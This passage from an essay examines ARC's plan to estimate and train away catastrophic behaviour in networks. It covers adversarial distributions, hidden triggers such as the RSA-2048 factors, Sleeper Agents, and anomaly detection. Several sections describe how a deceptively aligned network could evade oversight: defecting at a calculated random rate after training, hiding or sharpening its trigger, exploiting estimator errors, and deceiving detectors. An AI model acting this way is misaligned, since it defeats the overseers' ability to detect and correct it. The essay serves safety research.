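A generator also has to match the real-world distribution, and its training loss is weak evidence that it does so for rare inputs. Suppose that one real prompt in a million has all three of Matolcsi's properties, and that a generator produces such prompts only once in a trillion but is otherwise perfect. Its average loss is then only about 0.000013 nats per prompt above the best possible, which is too little to notice. An estimator that analysed the generator and the network perfectly would still underestimate the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a million.

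*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured how language models distort the distributions they learn. It used generative models trained on real text to define artificial languages in which every sequence has a known probability, then trained new models on samples from these languages and compared their probabilities with the true ones. The new models tended to spread probability too evenly over the possible sequences. The artificial languages were probably less structured than real ones, though the paper's experiments suggest that this may make them easier to learn. Current models are far larger, so the size of the effect may be quite different. A generator with this tendency would produce too many strange inputs and too few ordinary ones, which could raise or lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, depending on which kind of input triggers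 it.

Even a description that matched today's text would not be enough for 2032. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that a formal description of the real world will have to come from machine learning, and that the learned hypotheses about the data "do need to generalize well". ARC's plan would therefore replace guesswork about how the network generalizes with a calculation, but the description of the inputs would still have to generalize from old data to new data in the ordinary way. This may be an easier problem, since a hypothesis about the data has no aims of its own. Christiano places real-world phenomena in a second phase, after purely computational ones, and *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

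### Web searches and other people

Even a fully specified set of prompts may not determine what a network reads. Matolcsi asks how to estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from an English dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". Anyone can write down this input distribution exactly, but he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because an answer could drift toward that ending in so many unlikely ways.

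If ChatGPT can also search the web while it writes, the estimate depends on what it finds there. D′ then has to describe how the web would respond to every query the model might send, which no collection of prompts contains. The model also chooses its queries, so the frequency of a page on the web is a poor guide to how often the model will see it. A rarely visited page is almost certain to appear if the model searches for its exact title. The 2032 network could look up the date instead of inferring the year from incidental details.

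A tool such as a Python interpreter is easier to handle because it is itself a program, so ARC can treat it as part of the computation and explain it along with the network. For everything else, ARC proposed in its 2026 reply using learned facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns correct answers. These would take the same flexible form as the facts that neural networks learn.

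A fact about how the environment responds is only as reliable as the interactions it was learned from. A million routine queries may help little in predicting the reply to a query that the model sends for the first time when it believes it is 2032. The same applies to people's responses. If the model can ask an employee to order chemicals, an estimate has to include the chance that the employee agrees, which depends on how persuasively the model asks. If the model builds another AI system to do the work, ARC doesn't promise an answer, because the model itself would be uncertain whether the new system was aligned.

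## What happens when an adversary chooses the distribution?

Developers could also use an estimator during training, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) outlines in *Competing with sampling*. One process searches for an input distribution D′ that maximizes the estimated probability of catastrophe, while training changes the network M to minimize it. Matolcsi describes the estimate as just a number to push down, so D′ doesn't have to match the inputs M will receive after training. He thinks the idea is promising and that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. But he adds that a worst-case guarantee will eventually require a meaningful estimate.

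Write M_θ for the network with parameters θ, and 𝒟 for the family of distributions that the search can use. The aim is then to find

min over θ of max over D′ in 𝒟 of G(M_θ, π, D′).

Developers also have to keep training M on its ordinary task, because a network that never does anything would get a perfect score. They must also keep updating π as M changes, because π describes M.

In the simplest version, from the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk, 𝒟 contains only Gaussians and the search adjusts their means and covariances. In an invented example, the input is a single number, the output is catastrophic when that number exceeds 6, and D′ has standard deviation 1 and a starting mean of 0. The probability of catastrophe is then about one in a billion. Ten thousand samples would almost certainly include no catastrophe, so they would not show which way to move the mean. An exact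 calculation shows that moving it from 0 to 0.1 raises the probability by about 84%. By repeating this step, the search can move the mean past 6, where most inputs are catastrophic and training has many catastrophic examples to learn from.

### A distribution instead of a trigger

In that example, the search ends at inputs that ordinary adversarial training could have used. It would always do so if the estimates were exact and D′ were unrestricted. The probability of catastrophe on D′ is an average over inputs, so it is highest when D′ puts all its probability on a single catastrophic input. The scheme has an advantage over ordinary adversarial training only when nobody can find such an input.

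Suppose M behaves catastrophically when three conditions hold, each depending on a different cryptographic hash of the whole input. Each condition holds for one random input in a million. A red team can find inputs that satisfy any one condition, but it can't combine those inputs to satisfy all three, because changing any part of an input changes all three hashes. Finding an input that satisfies all three would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. An estimator that recognizes the conditions can estimate the probability as 10⁻¹⁸ without such an input, and training can lower that probability by removing the branch the conditions control. The adversary only needs to find a distribution on which the trigger has some probability that the estimator can detect.

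The idea is older than ARC's current work. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits it to Christiano, who proposed that the adversary produce a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, instead of a complete input. He wanted it to still be easy enough for a network never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the network does behave unacceptably, if any exist.

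The first condition restricts what counts as a pseudo-input. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but a description of whatever inputs would make the network murderous is not. Such a description assumes the failure the adversary is supposed to look for, so even a safe network would fail on it. The post suggests replacing this restriction with a penalty for each description, equal to the probability that it fits an input after deployment multiplied by the probability of unacceptable behaviour if it does. Far-fetched descriptions would then have small penalties, but this would again require a good model of the inputs the network will receive.

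### Noise and red teams

ARC has two rough ideas for constructing D′. One is to add noise to the training inputs, although most of the results are unrealistic. To see how rare realistic ones can be, suppose that an old article of 1,000 fragments would convince the 2032 network if eight particular fragments changed to eight particular new ones and the rest stayed the same. The noise has a fixed probability of replacing each fragment with a random one from 50,000 possibilities. The best probability is 0.8%, which produces the convincing article about once in 10⁵⁸ attempts. At 10%, that falls to about once in 10⁹¹ attempts, because the noise almost always damages the rest of the article. ARC still thinks that making a network safer on random inputs might make it safer in practice.

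ARC's other idea is to treat a red team's whole procedure as a distribution. For example, the team might use another AI system to rewrite training inputs or invent catastrophic ones. Such a procedure turns random choices into inputs, so one can ask how likely it is to succeed even if it never has. Suppose a team knows which eight details of the article to change and has 50 candidates for each, one of which is right. If it picks at random, it produces the convincing article with probability 1/50⁸, or about one in 39 trillion. This is far more likely than with noise, but a billion attempts would still have only about a 0.003% chance of producing it.

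In this case, the team may not need an estimator if a separate neuron checks each detail. It can try the 50 candidates for one detail at a time and see which one activates that detail's neuron. Estimating the probability helps more when the details interact, as the three hashes do.

Matolcsi doubts that people can construct suitable distributions. He thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and harder still to predict that a network might misbehave on one when nobody can point to a specific input where it would.

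Hilton's proposal to randomize the uncertain details of an article partly answers this, because then only some of the samples have to be convincing. But the convincing samples can't be too rare for the estimator. In ARC's tests on random networks, even the best method was little better than guessing zero for probabilities below about two in a hundred million, which is almost a million times larger than one in 39 trillion.

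Randomizing also requires knowing what to randomize. An audience member at Hilton's talk mentioned the human taste for ice cream, which nobody would have predicted. Someone who knew only what early humans ate could randomize the amounts of fruit, meat and honey without ever including a frozen dessert. An automated search might do better because it could use the estimates instead of a person's guesses, but it would still be limited to distributions in 𝒟.

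The red team also can't include a situation it doesn't know about or can't produce. ARC accepts that neither of its ideas would detect every deceptively aligned network.

### Hiding a trigger instead of removing it

For a network with a trigger, the probability of catastrophe on D′ is roughly the probability that an input passes the trigger's check times the probability that a catastrophe follows when one does. Developers want training to lower the second probability, but lowering the first reduces the estimate just as well.

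Suppose the 2032 network also checks a ninth detail, for which the red team again has 50 candidates. The estimated probability falls from one in 39 trillion to about one in two quadrillion, but the network is as dangerous as before, because the real articles in 2032 still pass every check. The search can be extended to randomize the ninth detail, if it can detect that the detail matters.

Ordinary adversarial training can cause a similar problem. *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models with hidden triggers, reports that this training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the bad behaviour.

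One remedy is to choose a D′ that holds the first number constant. If D′ contains only articles indistinguishable from real ones written in 2032, a stricter check doesn't lower the estimate, and only a change in what follows the check will. But nobody can produce those articles today, so the estimator would have to work from a description of them.

### Errors that training can exploit

Training can also lower the estimate by making the estimator wrong. Matolcsi warns about this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target.

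Suppose an output is catastrophic when a number y exceeds 6. An estimator of the probability of catastrophe calculates the mean and variance of y correctly, but treats y as Gaussian. For one network, y is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2, and the estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is right. For another, y is 10 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the others. Its standard deviation is only 0.1, so the estimate is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰, although the true probability is 10⁻⁴. Training that moved from the first network to the second would lower the estimate by hundreds of orders of magnitude while making catastrophes about 350 times as common.

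Layer-by-layer modelling has a similar weakness. Its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe halves each time training makes the catastrophe depend on one more comparison between two copies of the same complicated function, even though the network's behaviour doesn't change.

The search for D′ exploits overestimates, because it looks for distributions on which the estimate is high, whether or not it should be. Training may then make the network less useful to prevent catastrophes that could never happen, but this is less dangerous than an estimate that is too low.

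*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system that supplies its training signal, and less likely to do so when its training goal is largely independent of the helper's output. This suggests keeping a second estimator out of training and using it only to check the result. Hilton mentions using estimates to select models, which is also less likely to exploit their errors than training against the estimates at every step. Choosing the best of 1,000 finished networks applies only about 10 bits of selection, whereas gradient descent can adjust every parameter thousands of times.

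The matching sampling principle offers limited protection because it covers only average accuracy over random contexts, and the search chooses D′ deliberately. According to the train-and-explain version, even if the training algorithm exploits the estimator G, some explaining algorithm would still lead G to accurate estimates for the resulting network. But developers may have used a different explaining algorithm during training, one whose explanations the network has learned to exploit.

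M might also learn to produce catastrophic actions that the detector C doesn't recognize, and even a perfect estimate of how often C gives an alarm would then miss them. ARC's planned remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which uses an explanation of why C normally gives no alarm to identify inputs where it gives none for an unusual reason. Let A(x) be 1 for those inputs and 0 for the rest. ARC would then train M to lower the average of

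max{C(M(x)), A(x)},

while the search looks for a D′ that raises it. A network that deceives C would still get a bad score, provided that A recognizes the deception as unusual.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Some triggers are nearly impossible to include in D′ by random choice. In Christiano's example, a network waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. That number has 2,048 bits, so its two factors should have about 1,024 bits each. About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves about 2¹⁰²³/710, or 2¹⁰¹³·⁵, primes with exactly 1,024 bits. Two of them are factors of RSA-2048, so if each input from D′ contains a random prime of that size, the chance that it is a factor is of order 2⁻¹⁰¹³, or about 10⁻³⁰⁵.

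No practical training signal can register a probability this small. The 32-bit arithmetic often used for neural networks rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Training could avoid this by lowering the logarithm of the estimate instead, but the trigger would still contribute almost nothing compared with other causes of catastrophe. If accidents have a total probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, removing the trigger entirely would lower the total by only one part in 10²⁶⁵.

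ARC replies that D′ should not have to be a distribution anyone can sample from. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that the family 𝒟 must be flexible enough to train this behaviour out of M even if nobody can factorize RSA-2048. Hilton similarly suggests defining a distribution implicitly, for example as all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros.

For RSA-2048, D′ could be "inputs that contain two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". Mathematicians know that such numbers exist, because they have shown that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The estimator can infer, without finding the numbers, that M will multiply them, compare the product with RSA-2048 and find a match, because the description of D′ guarantees one. The estimated probability of catastrophe then rises from 10⁻³⁰⁵ to nearly 1.

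This reasoning requires the estimator to recognize that a circuit inside M performs the same multiplication as the description. Someone also has to think of the description. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes having the model help oversee itself, with human involvement and more computation, so that the overseer can identify every condition the model can identify. A trigger could also be so well hidden in the finished parameters that the estimator needs advice to find it. Hilton accepts that this may happen with deliberately planted triggers, known as backdoors.

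An implicit description may also fit no input. The same post considers a network with a branch that runs only if a trigger appears, where nobody can prove that the trigger is possible. Asking what the network would do if the trigger appeared might still be useful, and in many cases developers would lose nothing by removing the branch. But a search that can use any description can also use descriptions that assume the network fails, which Christiano's first condition was meant to exclude.

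Matolcsi also mentions the option of relying entirely on mechanistic anomaly detection. Nobody would have to predict the trigger, because the detector examines each input as it arrives. When an input contains the real factors, the network would produce its output by a different mechanism than in training, and the detector could raise an alarm before anyone acts on the output.

### Why no estimator can always be accurate

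Even with a well-chosen D′, estimators face a general limit. According to the Alignment Research Center's post on tail risk, accurately estimating the average output of an efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves all such problems.

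The standard example is a type of logical formula called a 3-CNF. It has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins up to three variables, some of them negated, with "or". ARC gives the example

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

The network in the earlier example behaves catastrophically when its input, here n random bits, satisfies a given 3-CNF formula. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the probability of catastrophe is zero, and otherwise it is at least 2⁻ⁿ. An estimator that was always right to within a factor of a million would return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. The difficulty is with small probabilities, since ten thousand random samples are enough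 to estimate any probability to within about one percentage point.

A clause with three different variables fails only if all three have the wrong value, so it holds for 7/8 of assignments. If we treat m such clauses as independent, the estimated probability that they all hold is (7/8)ᵐ. This is exact if no two clauses share a variable. ARC's example has three clauses that share variables, and the estimate is about 0.67. But for any two of these clauses, some variable is negated in one and not in the other, so they can't both fail. Each clause fails on 4 of the 32 assignments, so 20 satisfy the formula, and the true probability is 20/32, or 0.625.

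For a randomly chosen formula, (7/8)ᵐ is a sound estimate even when clauses share variables. If the negations are chosen at random, any given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, independently of the other clauses, so the average probability over all such formulas is exactly (7/8)ᵐ.

The estimate can still be wrong about every individual formula. With 200 clauses and 20 variables, the estimate is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². But there are only about a million assignments, so the true probability is either zero or at least about one in a million. It is zero for all but at most about one in 380,000 random formulas. The estimate is correct on average over random formulas, and nobody is likely to find a much better one quickly for every formula.

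Now suppose someone chooses the formula. They could pick an assignment first and use only clauses that it satisfies, which makes the true probability at least 380,000 times the independence estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Or they could include x₁, unnegated, in all 200 clauses. Half of all assignments make x₁ true and so satisfy the formula, but the estimate stays the same.

An estimator can correct for patterns like this once it detects them. If x₁ appears in exactly 20 clauses and is never negated, treating x₁ true and x₁ false as separate cases raises the estimate about sevenfold. Combining corrections for many variables is harder. ARC describes a method based on linear regression that reduces the average squared error but can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

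A trained network is like a selected formula, and ARC writes that treating it as random would give a terrible estimate. The estimator therefore needs the information about training that ARC hopes to collect. In adversarial training, the adversary's search also selects D′, so the estimator may also need a record of that search.

### Deliberate and accidental catastrophes

Because of this barrier, ARC aims only for estimates that are good enough to tell whether a network might cause a catastrophe deliberately. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a network is extremely unlikely to produce one by accident. A deceptively aligned network would produce them much more often, because it would sometimes decide to. The estimator wouldn't have to calculate the rate of accidents, as long as it detected the conditions under which the network might make that decision.

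Suppose the probability of catastrophe on D′ is 10⁻³⁰ for a harmless network and 10⁻¹² for a deceptive one. Even if each estimate is wrong by up to a factor of a million, the harmless network's estimate is at most 10⁻²⁴ and the deceptive one's is at least 10⁻¹⁸, so the two are still easy to tell apart.

Some deceptive networks might not depend on a trigger at all. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a network that can't distinguish training from deployment and therefore acts at random, hoping that its first catastrophe will come after deployment. Suppose that there are n inputs in training and m afterwards, and that developers discard the network if it acts during training. If it acts on each input with probability ε, its chance of success is

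(1 − ε)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ).

The chance that the network gets through n training inputs without acting, then acts on at least one of m later inputs, is highest when (1 − ε)ᵐ = n/(n + m). If n and m are both a billion, ε is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The network then has an even chance of getting through training and, if it does, an even chance of acting later. A good estimator could detect this on the training distribution, without searching for D′.

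ARC's weaker aim depends on deliberate catastrophes being much more common than accidental ones. That is plausible for an action as elaborate as building a doomsday device, but simpler failures may happen by accident quite often. For example, an engineering assistant's arithmetic mistake could make a bridge collapse. If C counts that as a catastrophe, accidents could be more common than deliberate harm.

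False alarms can hide the gap too. If C wrongly marks one harmless action in a billion as catastrophic, the estimates for both networks will be about 10⁻⁹, and the deceptive network's estimate will be higher by only one part in a thousand. An estimator that may be wrong by a factor of a million can't detect that difference. The search could make this worse by finding distributions on which false alarms are common.

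The deceptive network also has to act on D′ at least occasionally. ARC expects that even a network very good at recognizing tests will sometimes mistake one for a real opportunity. This is reasonable for a network that infers the date from a newspaper article, because a good enough forgery could fool it. But a network that acts only when given the factors of RSA-2048 can check them by exact multiplication, so no forgery will work if its arithmetic is reliable.
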